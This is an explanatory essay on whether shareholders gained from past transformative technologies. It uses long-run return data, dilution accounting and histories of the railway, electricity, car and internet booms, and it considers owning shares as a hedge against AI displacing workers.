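# Do transformative technologies deliver returns to ordinary shareholders?

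## How gains from a new technology reach shareholders or miss them

Steam power, railways, electricity and computing each made the economies that adopted them much richer. Economists and financial historians have used share prices, company records, national accounts and formal models to study whether these technologies also enriched ordinary shareholders. Artificial intelligence has made the question relevant to workers deciding whether to own shares. If AI systems came to do much of today's paid work, wages could fall while output and profits rose, and workers might protect themselves by owning part of the profits through the stock market. That protection depends on the profits reaching the kinds of shares workers can buy, and on those shares being priced low enough for buyers to gain.

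A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes other inventions possible. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, applied these three criteria, which come from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, to electricity and information technology in the United States. They dated each era from the year the technology reached 1% adoption in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Electricity spread more evenly across industries, while information technology improved faster. In both eras, productivity at first grew more slowly than in the decades before, so many years can pass before a new technology produces extra output from which anyone could gain. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, judges that AI is likely to be another general-purpose technology.

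Here, an ordinary shareholder is someone who holds a broad mix of listed shares bought at market prices, usually through a pension or an index fund (a fund that holds the companies in a market index in proportion to each company's size). The term excludes company founders, early backers and skilled stock pickers. The total return on a share is the change in its price plus its dividends, with the dividends reinvested. The real return is the total return minus inflation. A hedge is an asset that pays more when its owner's other income falls, much as fire insurance pays out when the owner's house burns.

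### Output, profits and the return on a share

A new technology can make the economy richer without raising total profits, and higher total profits do not always bring a higher return per share. Competition may pass the whole benefit of a new machine to customers, so output grows but profits do not. If total profits and the number of shares both double, profit per share stays the same. Even when profit per share grows, someone who paid a very high price for the share may earn little.

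Over the long run in the United States, earnings per share have grown more slowly than total profits. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, found that corporate profits stayed at about 8–10% of gross domestic product (GDP) from 1929 to 2000, apart from the Great Depression, so total profits grew about as fast as the economy. Earnings and dividends per share grew roughly two percentage points a year more slowly. Straehl and Ibbotson (2017), in *The Long-Run Drivers of Stock Returns*, found a compatible result for 1871–2014 using total payouts, which are dividends plus share buybacks. Total payouts grew in line with GDP, and payouts per share grew in line with productivity.

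A short piece of accounting ties these quantities together:

return ≈ dividend yield + growth of dividends per share + change in valuation

growth of dividends per share ≈ growth of output + change in the profit share − dilution

The dividend yield is a year's dividend divided by the share price. The change in valuation is the percentage change in the price-dividend ratio, which is the share price divided by a year's dividend. The profit share is the fraction of output that companies keep as profit. The formula uses its percentage change, so a rise from 10% of output to 11% counts as 10%. Dilution is the fall in an existing share's claim on total profits when companies issue new shares or new companies join the market. The second line also assumes that companies pay out a steady fraction of their profits.

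*A Supply Model of the Equity Premium* (Grinold, Kroner and Siegel, 2011) uses a similar formula, with earnings in place of dividends, and calls it "essentially an identity, not an assumption". Anyone who expects a high return from shares must therefore expect it from one of these terms. For the large American companies in the S&P index between 1926 and 2010, the paper reports a total return of 9.87% a year. Dividends supplied 4.10 percentage points, inflation 2.99, real growth of earnings per share 1.91, and rising valuations 0.58, with a small remainder from reinvesting dividends within the year. Dividends therefore made up more than half of the real return, while earnings growth, which is what people usually have in mind when they buy into a new technology, made up less than a third.

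A buyback works like a dividend for index fund investors, because the fund sells a few shares back to the company to keep its holdings in proportion and receives cash. Straehl and Ibbotson count buybacks as part of the yield, as do Grinold and colleagues. An analyst who does this and also subtracts the same buyback from dilution counts it twice.

As Grinold and colleagues point out, profits cannot outgrow GDP forever, because they would eventually take all of national income and leave nothing for labour or government. But a profit share of 10% is far below that limit. If profits rose from 10% to 20% of output over twenty years, that alone would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to the growth of total profits, more than the real growth rate of earnings per share from 1926 to 2010. A technology that replaced a large part of paid work could plausibly cause a shift of that size. The past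 stability of the profit share is weak evidence against this, since no earlier technology replaced labour so broadly.

### Where else the gains can go

Some of the gains from a new technology go to consumers instead of shareholders, through lower prices. Ritter (2005), in *Economic growth and equity returns*, argues that technological change raises profits only where firms have lasting monopolies, which he thinks are rare. When every airline can buy the same better aircraft, fares fall until the airlines earn about what they earned before. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's measure, the price of computing fell at least a hundred times as fast as the price of electricity had. Economists use the word "appropriability" for the share of an innovation's total benefit that the innovating firm keeps as profit.

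Workers can take part of the gains through wages. Employees with scarce skills may bargain for a share of their firm's extra profit, and Ritter argues that shareholders gain only if both this bargaining and the entry of competitors are limited. More slowly, saving and investment can raise pay across the economy by giving each worker more equipment. Neither route is certain to raise wages. Kishtainy, drawing on the work of the historian Robert Allen, recounts that output per worker rose in Britain during the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and that wages caught up with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Hand-loom weavers suffered displacement, meaning they lost income because a new technology did their work.

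Another part of the gains goes to founders and private owners. An index fund buys a new company only once it has listed, at a price that already reflects whatever the company achieved in private. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote to Chen's specification, uses the term restricted equity for founders' stakes, shares in companies before they list, and other holdings that the public cannot buy. Some of the relevant firms may not exist yet, so nobody can buy their shares. Gârleanu and Panageas (2025) model this difficulty in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*. In their model, new firms raise total production but take profits from old ones, and most of the gain goes to a very small number of the new innovators. These founders would like to sell their whole stake in advance to spread the risk, but must keep part of it because of conflicts of interest with outside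 investors. Private-equity funds give the public only partial access, since each fund holds some of the new firms and may miss the few that succeed.

Newly issued shares are the fourth destination, and the one that surprises people most, because it operates even when listed companies make all the profits. Suppose a market doubles in total value over some years, and half of the increase consists of shares that companies sold along the way to pay for new plant. Someone who held the original shares has gained 50%. The rest belongs to whoever put in the new money. Bernstein and Arnott measure dilution in just this way, by comparing the growth of the market's total value with the growth of its price index:

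net dilution = (1 + c) / (1 + r) − 1

where c is the proportional increase in total market value and r the proportional increase in the price index. In the example c is 1 and r is 0.5, so net dilution is one third: for every three shares at the start there are four at the end. The original holders have not been robbed, since the new money bought real assets. They simply have no claim on the profits those assets earn, unless they supplied some of the money themselves, and an index investor who did so had to find the cash from dividends or savings.

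Bernstein and Arnott argue that new technology makes dilution worse. Rapid change makes existing plant obsolete "as surely as bombs and bullets", they say, and rebuilding requires so much new capital that existing owners lose more through dilution than they gain from faster growth. They draw an analogy with countries that rebuilt after the world wars, where dividends per share fell far behind GDP, but a war differs from an invention in many ways. Jovanovic and Rousseau provide more direct evidence that in the electricity and computing eras, more firms joined and left the stock market, and new firms invested more relative to established ones, than at other times. That makes higher dilution likely during a technological upheaval, but it does not show whether the increase exceeds the extra growth. On the other hand, part of ordinary dilution comes from population growth, because extra workers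 need extra capital, and Grinold and colleagues suspect that dilution is higher where population grows faster. Growth from productivity alone would lack that component.

Finally, the gains can go to earlier shareholders, who sold at prices that already included them. Ritter illustrates this with a share that pays $1 a year whatever its price. If the price stays at $10 for two years, the holder earns 10% a year. If it goes from $10 to $100 and back to $10, a holder who reinvests earns only a little over 5% a year, because the first dividend buys a hundredth of a share instead of a tenth. Someone who sold at $100 received ten times the starting price, while the buyer lost 89% in a year.

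### An invented example

The terms can change together, and their combined effect is easy to misjudge without numbers. Suppose an economy grows 2% a year after inflation, with dilution of 1% and a constant profit share. A share costs $100 and pays a $3 annual dividend. Investors then learn that a new technology will raise growth to 4%, but will also raise dilution to 2.5% by bringing many new companies and much new investment. Their enthusiasm immediately pushes the share price up to $150.

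| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 2% | 4% |
| Dilution | 1% | 2.5% |
| Growth of dividends per share | 1% | 1.5% |
| Dividend yield | 3% | 2% |
| Expected real return | 4% | 3.5% |

People who already held the share make a one-time gain of 50%. People who buy afterwards can expect 3.5% a year, down from 4% before the news. After thirty years, the economy is about 80% larger than it would have been, but $100 invested just after the news has grown to only about $281, compared with $324 under the old conditions. Even with the lower return, existing holders would stay ahead of where the old conditions would have left them for about 84 years.

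Most workers are both existing shareholders and later buyers. A 60-year-old with a full pension is mostly an existing shareholder, while a 25-year-old is mostly a later buyer, who will pay for nearly all of their shares out of future wages.

The example depends mostly on two assumptions, the rate of dilution and the size of the price jump. If dilution had stayed at 1%, dividends per share would grow 3% a year and later buyers could expect a 5% return, even at the higher price. If buyers had insisted on the old 4% return, the price would have risen only to $120, which is what the faster dividend growth justifies by itself. The remaining $30 comes from their willingness to accept a lower return. They may have been too hopeful, or they may have had a reason to accept less. If enthusiasm faded and the yield went back to 3% over the following ten years, the falling valuation would take about 4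 percentage points a year from later buyers' return, leaving it at roughly zero.

The share price could also fall on the news. Ritter reports an argument by the economist Paul Romer that people who expect to be much richer are less willing to put off spending, so they demand a higher return before they will save. If they demanded 5% in the example, the share would drop to about $86. Existing shareholders would then lose from a technology that made the country richer, and later buyers would earn higher returns than before.

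### Two questions for the evidence

Shares are a hedge for workers only if broad shareholders gain when workers lose, so it isn't enough to show that shareholders gained from past technologies. A technology that raises wages and share prices together is welcome, but it gives workers extra money when they already have more, whereas insurance has to provide money when pay falls.

An asset can be a good hedge and a poor investment on average, as fire insurance is, or the reverse. If enough people want the protection, they will bid up the asset's price and lower its return. Chen proposes that AI share prices are high partly because buyers accept a lower return on shares that would pay off when AI had cut their consumption. The same motive could account for the extra $30 in the invented example.

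The interests of workers and shareholders conflict most directly over the profit share in the return identity, because for a given output, a larger profit share usually means a smaller labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers. In *How the Wealth Was Won*, Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025) studied the United States from 1989 to 2017, when the real value of corporate equity per head of population rose 7.2% a year. They attribute 40% of the increase to a shift of rewards towards shareholders, mainly at the expense of labour, and only 25% to economic growth. The 7.2% figure includes shares issued during the period, so it doesn't measure the price gain on a share held from the start. It overstates that gain if dilution is faster than population growth and understates it if dilution is slower.

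## What a century of industry returns shows

The longest consistent record of what shareholders have earned comes from three financial historians, Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton. They have updated it every year since 2000 in a yearbook now sponsored by UBS and formerly by Credit Suisse. Their database covers shares, bonds and inflation in 35 markets, with unbroken records of share returns from 1900 for 21 of them.

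### Building the series

For the United States, the three historians join several indexes end to end. *Long-Run Asset Returns* (Chambers, Dimson and colleagues, 2023) lists them in order. An index by Wilson and Jones covers 1900–25. The later data come from the University of Chicago's Center for Research in Security Prices, whose index covers every share on the New York Stock Exchange from 1926 and on all the major American exchanges from 1962. Each index gives a total return for every year, and compounding these returns gives the final value of a dollar invested at the start of 1900. From 1926 companies are weighted by market value, as in an index fund, and the returns are what a shareholder kept after dilution.

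The 2015 Yearbook (Credit Suisse, 2015) takes its American industry returns for 1900–25 from indexes that Alfred Cowles compiled in the 1930s, and those for 1926–2014 from data that the finance professor Kenneth French maintains. Cowles covered 57 industries, 20 of them from 1900, and French covers 49, 40 of them from 1926. Only fifteen industries have data for the whole period, and none of these is banking or insurance, because Cowles left out financial companies. For Britain, the Yearbook uses the historians' own indexes, built from the hundred largest companies up to 1955, but the post-war government nationalised the railways, utilities, steel and coal, which interrupted those series. Long comparisons between railways and newer forms of transport therefore rely on American data alone.

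### The market as a whole

*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) reports that American shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025. Also after inflation, a dollar invested in shares grew to $3,296, a dollar in government bonds to $7.50 and a dollar in Treasury bills to $1.80. In 1900 almost nobody had driven a car, used an electric light or flown. An investor who held the whole American market through electrification, cars, aviation and computing did very well.

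Nobody can measure how much of the 6.6% came from those technologies, because there is no second United States that went without electricity and computers to compare with. Shares would have paid a return in a century without inventions, because investors want to be paid for bearing risk. Even a dividend that never grows provides a return, and dividends made up more than half of the real return in Grinold and colleagues' figures.

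Countries can be roughly compared because the same inventions reached most of them. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton) puts the real return on shares from 1900 to 2023 at 6.5% a year in the United States, 4.5% in the median country and 4.4% in Japan. Austria also had electric light, cars and computers, but its shares did worst of the 21 markets with continuous records. Wars, inflation and politics evidently mattered a great deal to shareholders.

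Steam, railways and the telegraph were transformative technologies of the nineteenth century. Yet Chambers and colleagues conclude that before 1900 American shares returned hardly more than bonds, and British shares only a little more. The early data are poor, and a small gap could mean that bonds did well rather than that shares did badly. Still, these returns do not support the idea that a century of invention guarantees shareholders a large reward for taking risk.

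The 6.6% return is before fees, taxes and trading costs, and for most of the century no ordinary saver could buy an index fund. The period is also a poor test of shares as insurance, because American workers' pay rose greatly over the same years.

### Why the American record flatters

The United States had about 15% of the world's share value in 1900 and has about 62% now. Part of the rise came from strong returns and part from large issues of new shares. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2006), in *The Worldwide Equity Premium*, compare forecasting from the US record to forecasting Microsoft's future return from its past one. They call this error success bias, because the past return of a winner chosen in hindsight is too high to be a fair guide.

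Shares outside the United States returned 4.3% a year after inflation for an American investor from 1900 to 2023. Dimson and colleagues calculate in the 2024 edition that an American who invested only at home over those 124 years ended with more than twelve times as much as one who invested only abroad. *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, which covers 39 markets with records going back as far as the 1920s, shows a similar gap in share prices alone. American prices rose about 5% a year after inflation, against a median of about 1.5% elsewhere. An investor in 1900 could not have known which country would do best. A worldwide portfolio that included American shares would have earned a return between the two.

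Survivorship bias is a related error, in which researchers leave out failed investments because no one kept up the records for them. Russia made up about 6% of world share value in 1900, and its shareholders lost everything after the revolution of 1917, as did shareholders in China in 1949. The three historians count both countries as total losses in their world index. Leaving them out would overstate the average shareholder's past returns.

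### Railways and their rivals

Someone who bought the whole American market in 1900 put 63% of their money into railways, which soon began losing traffic to cars, trucks and aircraft. Railways make up less than 1% of the market today. About 80% of the value listed in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct, and about 70% of today's is in industries that were small or did not exist in 1900.

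Railway shares nevertheless beat the market. The values below are from the transport chart in Credit Suisse's 2015 Yearbook. They are for the end of 2014, with dividends reinvested, and are not adjusted for inflation. The last column shows the railways' final value divided by each alternative's.

| Series | First year | Value at end of 2014 | Railway investor's money as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
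| Railways | 1900 | $62,716 | – |
| Whole US market | 1900 | $39,134 | 1.6 |
| Road transport | 1926 | $10,570 | 5.9 |
| Airlines | 1934 | $7,090 | 8.8 |

There were no airlines to invest in in 1900, so the airline series starts in 1934. The series for bus and trucking companies starts in 1926. Each begins at the level the railway index had reached by then, so the $7,090 for airlines is what a dollar became after 34 years in railways and 81 in airlines. The figures therefore allow a fair comparison with railways from each series' start date. Airline investors fell behind railway investors by about 2.7% a year, and road transport investors by about 2%. The end values do not show how airlines performed relative to the whole market, because the market and railway indexes had diverged by 1934.

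An industry can shrink from 63% of the market to under 1% while its shareholders earn more than others, because its weight depends on the total value of its shares, while the return also includes the dividends paid out. In a hypothetical market, an old industry starts with 63% of the total value, and its shares pay 8% a year in dividends but never rise in price. All other shares pay 3% and rise 4% a year, and new issues add another 1% a year to their total value. Holders of the old industry earn 8% a year and everyone else earns about 7%, yet after a century the old industry's weight has dropped to about 1.3%.

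The example also explains why only a small investor could have ended up with $62,716. The investor had to use every dividend to buy more railway shares from someone else. Railway shareholders as a group had no one to buy from, so they spent their dividends or invested them in other industries.

Someone who bought railway shares in 1900 would have waited more than 70 years for them to overtake the market. The shares trailed badly until the early 1970s. Trucks on the new interstate highways took much of the railways' freight, cars took their short-distance passengers, and airlines took nearly all the long-distance ones. The railway company Penn Central failed in 1970, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy.

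The long-run figure recovered because railway shares rose from very low prices. The finance professor Jeremy Siegel, whose work the 2015 Yearbook draws on, judges in hindsight that the bankruptcies had left the shares too cheap. Deregulation, a reorganisation of the industry and large gains in productivity then raised profits. The investors who gained most had bought after the bankruptcies, when prices reflected expectations of further trouble.

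Most declining industries had no such recovery. Ten of the fifteen American industries with full records lagged the market, among them coal, steel and textiles. Shipbuilding and shipping did worst, returning 6.4% a year against 9.6% for the market. British canals did worse still. Their share prices fell by more than 70% in the 25 years after the first steam railway opened between Stockton and Darlington in 1825. The railways' record is good evidence that shareholders in a displaced industry can do well, but not that they are likely to.

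### Technology shares and the choice of end date

The choice of dates matters even more for technology shares. Credit Suisse's 2015 Yearbook reported that American hardware and software companies had returned 10.5% a year since 1995, against 9.9% for the market. Over twenty years, that difference left their shareholders with about a tenth more money than they would have earned in the market, but they had to hold on through the dot-com crash, when the sector fell 82%. A reader in 2015 could fairly have concluded that the internet had transformed the economy but given technology investors almost nothing beyond the market return.

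The 2026 edition led to a very different conclusion. Technology shares had returned 14.1% a year over 29 years, against 10.0% for the market, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026), which quotes from the edition. At those rates, $100 grew to about $4,600 in technology and about $1,600 in the market. The later period starts about two years after the earlier one, but so small a shift can hardly explain the difference, so most of the lead must have arisen after 2014.

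The result for people who bought technology shares at the peak in March 2000 also reversed. In 2015 the historians wrote that technology investors would be losing money only if they had bought between January and September 2000, so a buyer at the peak was still losing money after almost fifteen years. In the 2026 edition the same buyer was ahead of the whole American market. Both statements were correct at the time. For a worker who bought at 50 and retired at 65, the 2015 result was the one that mattered, while a worker who bought at 35 could wait for the later one.

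The later result isn't final either, because it depends on valuations in December 2025, when the figures end. UBS's *A look back in history to navigate uncertain markets* describes how worried investors were in late 2025 that AI shares were overvalued. If technology shares fell by about 65% relative to the market, they would lose their entire lead over the 29 years. They had a relative fall of roughly that size after March 2000, when they lost 82% while American shares as a whole lost 42% after inflation. A smaller fall would put someone who bought in March 2000 behind the market again, because that buyer missed the sector's gains in the late 1990s.

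A pension saver who buys shares every month has hundreds of purchase dates, so no single one decides the result. The retirement date matters more, because by then most of the savings are already in shares and a fall in valuations reduces the value of all of them at once.

### Industries picked with hindsight

To be among the fifteen American industries with records from 1900, an industry had to exist that year and survive until 2014. This excludes cars, aircraft, computers and most of modern medicine, the industries of greatest interest here. A list of industries that are large today would include them but introduce success bias, because it would omit new industries that listed with high hopes and faded. Credit Suisse's 2015 Yearbook concedes that hindsight is hard to avoid either way.

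An old British index shows how large the error can be. Its compilers reconstructed the years 1919–35 from thirty shares chosen from among the largest companies of 1935, which no investor in 1919 could have identified. On this index, shares beat Treasury bills by an average of 10.6% a year. Dimson and colleagues recount in their 2006 paper that the figure fell to 5.2% when they corrected the selection, so about half of the apparent reward came from choosing the shares with hindsight.

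Leaving out one large failure can distort measured returns similarly. Chambers and colleagues quote the finance scholar Edward McQuarrie on an index of early American shares that omitted the Second Bank of the United States. At its peak, the bank made up almost 30% of the market's value. Its shares then fell from $120 to $1.50 and never recovered. Any list of past technology companies made from memory carries the same risk, because people remember the companies that lasted.

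The records of new industries also leave out their early years. The airline series begins in 1934, about three decades after the first powered flight, and the technology series in the 2015 Yearbook begins in 1995, long after the first commercial computers. They omit what founders and early backers made or lost before those dates. This matters less for judging ordinary shareholders' returns, since the public could not buy most of those stakes. But people also bought listed shares in car, radio and computer companies in the early years, and the long industry charts include little information about their returns.

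### Why growth and returns part

A fast-growing industry is a good investment only if it grows faster than buyers expected when they set the price. Tobacco, which is not a transformative technology, had the highest return of the fifteen American industries, at 14.6% a year from 1900 to 2014. Part of the explanation may be that many investors refused to own it. The 2015 Yearbook reports a study by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, who found that American tobacco shares lagged by about 3% a year between 1947 and 1965, as the evidence that smoking causes cancer became known. From 1965 to 2006 they beat comparable companies by more than 3% a year. By then share prices already reflected the bad news, and each dollar invested bought more in dividends.

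Returns also differed between industries that grew out of the same invention. Judging by the order of industries in the Yearbook's chart, electrical equipment makers were among the five that beat the market over the 115 years, while utilities and telecommunications companies lagged it. All three industries grew enormously as electricity and the telephone spread, but an investor in 1900 who foresaw that growth would still have had to guess which of them would beat the market.

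The 2015 Yearbook summarises Alasdair Nairn's history of technology investing, which covers new technologies from canals to the internet. Most met ridicule at first and excessive enthusiasm later. The companies that made money for a long time usually had a monopoly or some other barrier against competitors. Nairn concluded that without such a barrier, the main winners tended to be founders, early backers and consumers. His cases are ones that historians remember, so they are subject to some hindsight bias.

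The historians also ran a test that avoids hindsight. At the start of each year from 1900 to 2014, they ranked existing industries by how cheap their shares were, using dividend yield or the ratio of accounting value to market value. They divided the ranking into five groups, held each group for a year, and then ranked the industries again, adding new ones as they appeared. In both the United States and Britain, the cheapest industries returned more than the most expensive ones, and ordinary measures of risk did not explain the gap. Since new industries tend to pay low dividends and have high prices relative to their assets, this suggests that buyers have on average paid somewhat too much for them.

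The evidence is weaker than it first looks, because many expensive industries are not new. The historians also ranked industries by their return over the previous year, and the top fifth went on to beat the bottom fifth by 6.1% a year in the United States and 5.3% in Britain. This result fits better with investors who are often slow to recognise good news and sometimes overreact later. If investors simply overreacted to every promising industry, the previous year's winners should have done badly.

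In the 2024 edition, Dimson and colleagues write that investors have, if anything, overvalued new industries and undervalued old ones. Yet in both 2015 and 2026 they advised investors to "shun neither new nor old industries". They think it is dangerous to assume that investors always err in the same direction, since investors may underrate a new technology or expect too much from a dying industry. The two positions are compatible because a small average tendency to overpay for new industries allows for large exceptions, and technology shares since 2014 have been a very large one.

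Investors in an index fund follow this advice automatically, because the fund holds every listed industry. But they have little money in a new industry while it is small and a lot once its shares have become expensive, though they gain from the rise in between.

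## What happened to investors in past technology booms

Index investors have the largest part of their holdings in a new industry when its shares are most expensive. How much they lose depends on how far those shares then fall and whether the rest of the market falls too. The best-known technology booms were in British canals and railways; American electricity, cars and radio before 1929; and the internet.

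### Canals and the Railway Mania

More than 60 British canal companies floated on the London Stock Exchange between the late eighteenth century and 1824. Excitement peaked in 1792 and a crash followed the next year, but no price index covers those years. The earliest, compiled by the economists Walt Rostow and Anna Schwartz, starts in 1811. According to Credit Suisse's 2015 Yearbook, it shows canal shares rising 140% between 1816 and 1824, just before steam railways began to take the canals' traffic. The index excludes dividends, but prices later fell so far that total returns over the forty years were probably low.

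Railway shares more than doubled in 1835 and then lost almost all of that gain. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), people still remembered this first railway boom as a success because the lines it financed eventually paid well. The Liverpool and Manchester, the first modern passenger railway, paid shareholders 9–10% a year on their original capital from 1835. Investors in the 1840s therefore had a precedent for expecting high dividends from new lines.

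The second boom, the Railway Mania, began in 1843. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, built weekly indexes for railways already running in 1843 and for 22 of the largest other companies, mostly banks, insurers, docks and canals. Railway share prices rose 72% by August 1845, then fell 57% by the end of 1850. Someone who held railway shares for the whole eight years gained about 7% in total, including dividends, while the other companies returned 57%. Someone who bought them at the peak lost 44% even after dividends.

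Dividends moved almost as much as prices. They rose from 4.4% of shareholders' original capital in 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, nearly two years after prices had peaked, and then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. Traffic kept growing throughout. Between 1847 and 1850 the ten largest railways increased their receipts by 44%, but they more than doubled the length of their lines and issued new shares to pay for the expansion. At the York and North Midland Railway, the lines that Parliament had authorised before the Mania earned 7.0% on their cost, those authorised in 1845 earned 0.6%, and those authorised in 1846 earned less than 0.1%. If half of a company's capital earns 7% and the other half earns 0.6%, the average shareholder gets 3.8%.

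The promoters had promised much more. Odlyzko finds that they typically forecast costs of £20,000 a mile and yearly revenue of £2,000 a mile. The lines cost 50–100% more than forecast and mostly brought in £1,000–1,500 a mile. Yearly revenue was therefore 2.5–5% of the cost instead of the expected 10%, and the company still had to pay for coal, wages and repairs out of it.

Odlyzko thinks these errors did far more damage than fraud. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, did falsify accounts and steal from his shareholders. Other companies made their profits look better by counting revenue from a half-finished branch while paying no dividend yet on the shares that had financed it. These tricks hid the poor returns for a time, but the new lines would have disappointed investors even with honest accounts.

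#### Who bought, and who gained

Women, clergymen and the working classes pledged little of the capital for new companies during the Mania, although popular accounts blame it on widows, clergymen and other amateurs. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined the lists of subscribers that new companies had to file with Parliament. Women and clergymen had pledged 1.2% of the capital and the working classes about 0.1%. Merchants had pledged 31%, and the top 1% of subscribers by amount had pledged nearly a third. In Scotland, where the names could be matched with bank records, at least 31% of railway subscribers already owned bank shares.

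For the peak year, the lists leave out small investors because they include only people who pledged £2,000 or more. They also record only the original subscribers, many of whom could sell quickly. Most of the gain on a new railway's shares came on the first day of trading, so it went to subscribers rather than to people who bought in the market. The directors decided who could subscribe, which made the shares somewhat like restricted equity.

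Paying in instalments magnified subscribers' gains and losses. They put down a deposit of about 10% and owed the rest in instalments, known as "calls", as building went ahead. Suppose a subscriber pays £5 on a £50 share. If investors come to expect the finished share to be worth £55, the £5 stake is worth £10. If they expect £45, the stake is worth nothing and the subscriber still owes £45. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that this implicit borrowing enlarged the boom and that the later calls for cash pushed prices down.

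Surviving shareholder registers of the Great Western Railway help show who lost money. Campbell and Turner classed people as gainers if they held shares in February 1843 and had sold them by February 1848, and as losers if they bought after February 1843 and still held shares in February 1848. There were many more losers than gainers. After allowing for other characteristics, women had a 51% chance of being losers and a 22% chance of being gainers, against 42% and 27% for men. Merchants were more often gainers. So amateurs probably did not cause the Railway Mania, but they fared worse in it than other investors.

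The subscription lists do not fit well with a harsher theory of the Railway Mania, that wealthy Londoners deliberately used it to swindle middle-class investors in the provinces. *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (McCartney and Arnold, 2003) discusses this theory, which came from the accounting scholar Rob Bryer. Directors of existing railways put up 15% of the capital for the new schemes, and their investments did no better than those of other experienced people.

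Even experienced investors anticipated railway dividends correctly for only the next two years and missed the fall that came after. Campbell compared dividend yields on railways and other companies in each of 417 weeks, and railways looked significantly overpriced in 80 of them. Once he allowed for the dividend growth that actually occurred over the next two years, railways did not look overpriced in any week. When he allowed for six years of growth, they looked overpriced in 41 weeks.

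Britain's railway network grew from about 2,500 miles in 1845 to 6,600 in 1850, during and after the Railway Mania. Much of it duplicated existing routes, but passengers gained from shorter journeys, and most of the fare cuts came before the crash. Shareholders gained much less, as dividends barely returned to their pre-Mania level over the following twenty years.

### Electricity, cars and radio up to 1929

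Electricity took a long time to spread through American factories. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's measure, its spread levelled off only around 1929, and output per hour did not start to rise faster until about 1915. The great crash came when factories had largely finished changing over, and nothing like the dot-com crash happened in the early years of electrification. American share prices fell 80% after adjusting for inflation in the three years from 1929, according to figures from The Economist that Pástor and Veronesi (2009) quote in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*.

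The car industry shows how hard it was to own the winners. The United States had more than 200 carmakers around 1909 and only a few dozen twenty years later, although output had multiplied. An investor who split money equally among ten firms, nine of which failed, needed the tenth to grow tenfold to break even. Even someone who bought the whole stock market would have missed Ford, the largest carmaker for most of the 1920s, which belonged to the Ford family and did not sell shares to the public until 1956.

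In electricity, debt was a greater danger to investors than competition, since most power companies had local monopolies. Holding companies borrowed money to buy control of power companies, and other holding companies then borrowed to buy control of the first ones. Suppose a power company is worth $100 million and owes $50 million, so its shares are worth $50 million. A holding company borrows $25 million to help buy those shares, which leaves its own shares worth $25 million. A second holding company borrows $12.5 million to help buy those, and the public owns the remaining $12.5 million through shares in the second company. If the power company's value falls by an eighth, the public's shares are worth nothing, even if the power company is still supplying all its customers. Samuel Insull's group of companies, which had sold shares to many of its own electricity customers, collapsed this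 way in 1932.

The Radio Corporation of America was the most famous stock of the 1920s. Its shares lost more than 90% of their value after 1929, while radio kept spreading through the Depression.

The 1920s boom partly reflected the value of companies' inventions. In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (2008), the economic historian Tom Nicholas studied how the market valued companies' patents between 1910 and 1939. Investors paid much more for patents in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and more for patents on better inventions. The crash did not lower the value of patents much relative to factories and machines. But for most of the 1930s, shares in high-technology firms did not return significantly more than other shares. Investors seem to have recognised which companies had good inventions and paid full price for their shares.

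### The internet and telecoms boom

American technology shares rose nine-fold in the five years to March 2000, then lost 82% in two and a half years. An investor who bought at the start of the rise and held throughout still gained about 60%, or roughly 6–7% a year. But companies sold large amounts of new shares when prices were high, so the average dollar invested earned less.

Ordinary savers invested through mutual funds and retirement accounts as well as by picking shares themselves. Index funds owned banks, oil companies and food makers as well as technology companies. Pástor and Veronesi compare the Nasdaq index, which has many technology companies, with an index of the older New York and American exchanges. The Nasdaq quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and had fallen back to its 1996 level by October 2002. The index of the older exchanges rose and fell much less.

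The internet kept growing through the crash, from about 30 million web servers in mid-2001 to 65 million four years later. But Pástor and Veronesi wrote in 2009 that billions of dollars' worth of the fibre-optic cable telecoms companies laid in the 1990s was still unused, despite the common view that everyone went on to use it. Even when a network found customers, its original shareholders might no longer own any of it. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, went bankrupt in 2002. Its creditors and a new investor took over the cables, and the old shares became worthless.

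### How common the pattern is

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined the share prices of companies that brought 51 major innovations to market between 1825 and 2000. Using statistical tests, it found bubbles, defined as a rapid rise in price followed by a decline, in 37 of the 51 cases. Bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when it made other products more valuable (as the smartphone did for apps), and when the public had heard more about it.

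More surprisingly, shares in the innovating companies beat the market over the whole bubble, including the decline. This benefited investors who owned the shares before the bubble began, but it is much weaker evidence about how those who bought during the bubble fared. The companies raised more new capital in larger bubbles, so many investors bought when prices were already high.

The 73% figure may include cases that many economists would not call bubbles. They often use the word to mean a price above what future profits justify, and a price can rise and fall without ever exceeding that level. The sample also has the same hindsight problem as the long industry records, and it includes only the innovators. An investor who bought their imitators may have done much worse.

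### Speculation, crash and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez argues in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that these booms are part of a regular sequence. In an "installation" period of twenty or thirty years, financiers put large sums, much of them speculative, into the new technology and build more infrastructure than anyone can yet use profitably. After a crash, governments and businesses reform their institutions. In the "deployment" period that follows, established companies spread the technology throughout the economy, and the gains reach far more people.

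The internet fits this pattern well. The three-year average of American productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005, after the speculators had lost their money. Railways fit less well. Britain had two railway booms within ten years, and investors did well out of the lines built after the first. Most of the track from the second boom opened after share prices had peaked, because subscribers still had to pay the remaining instalments on their shares. The crash therefore did not separate speculation from building.

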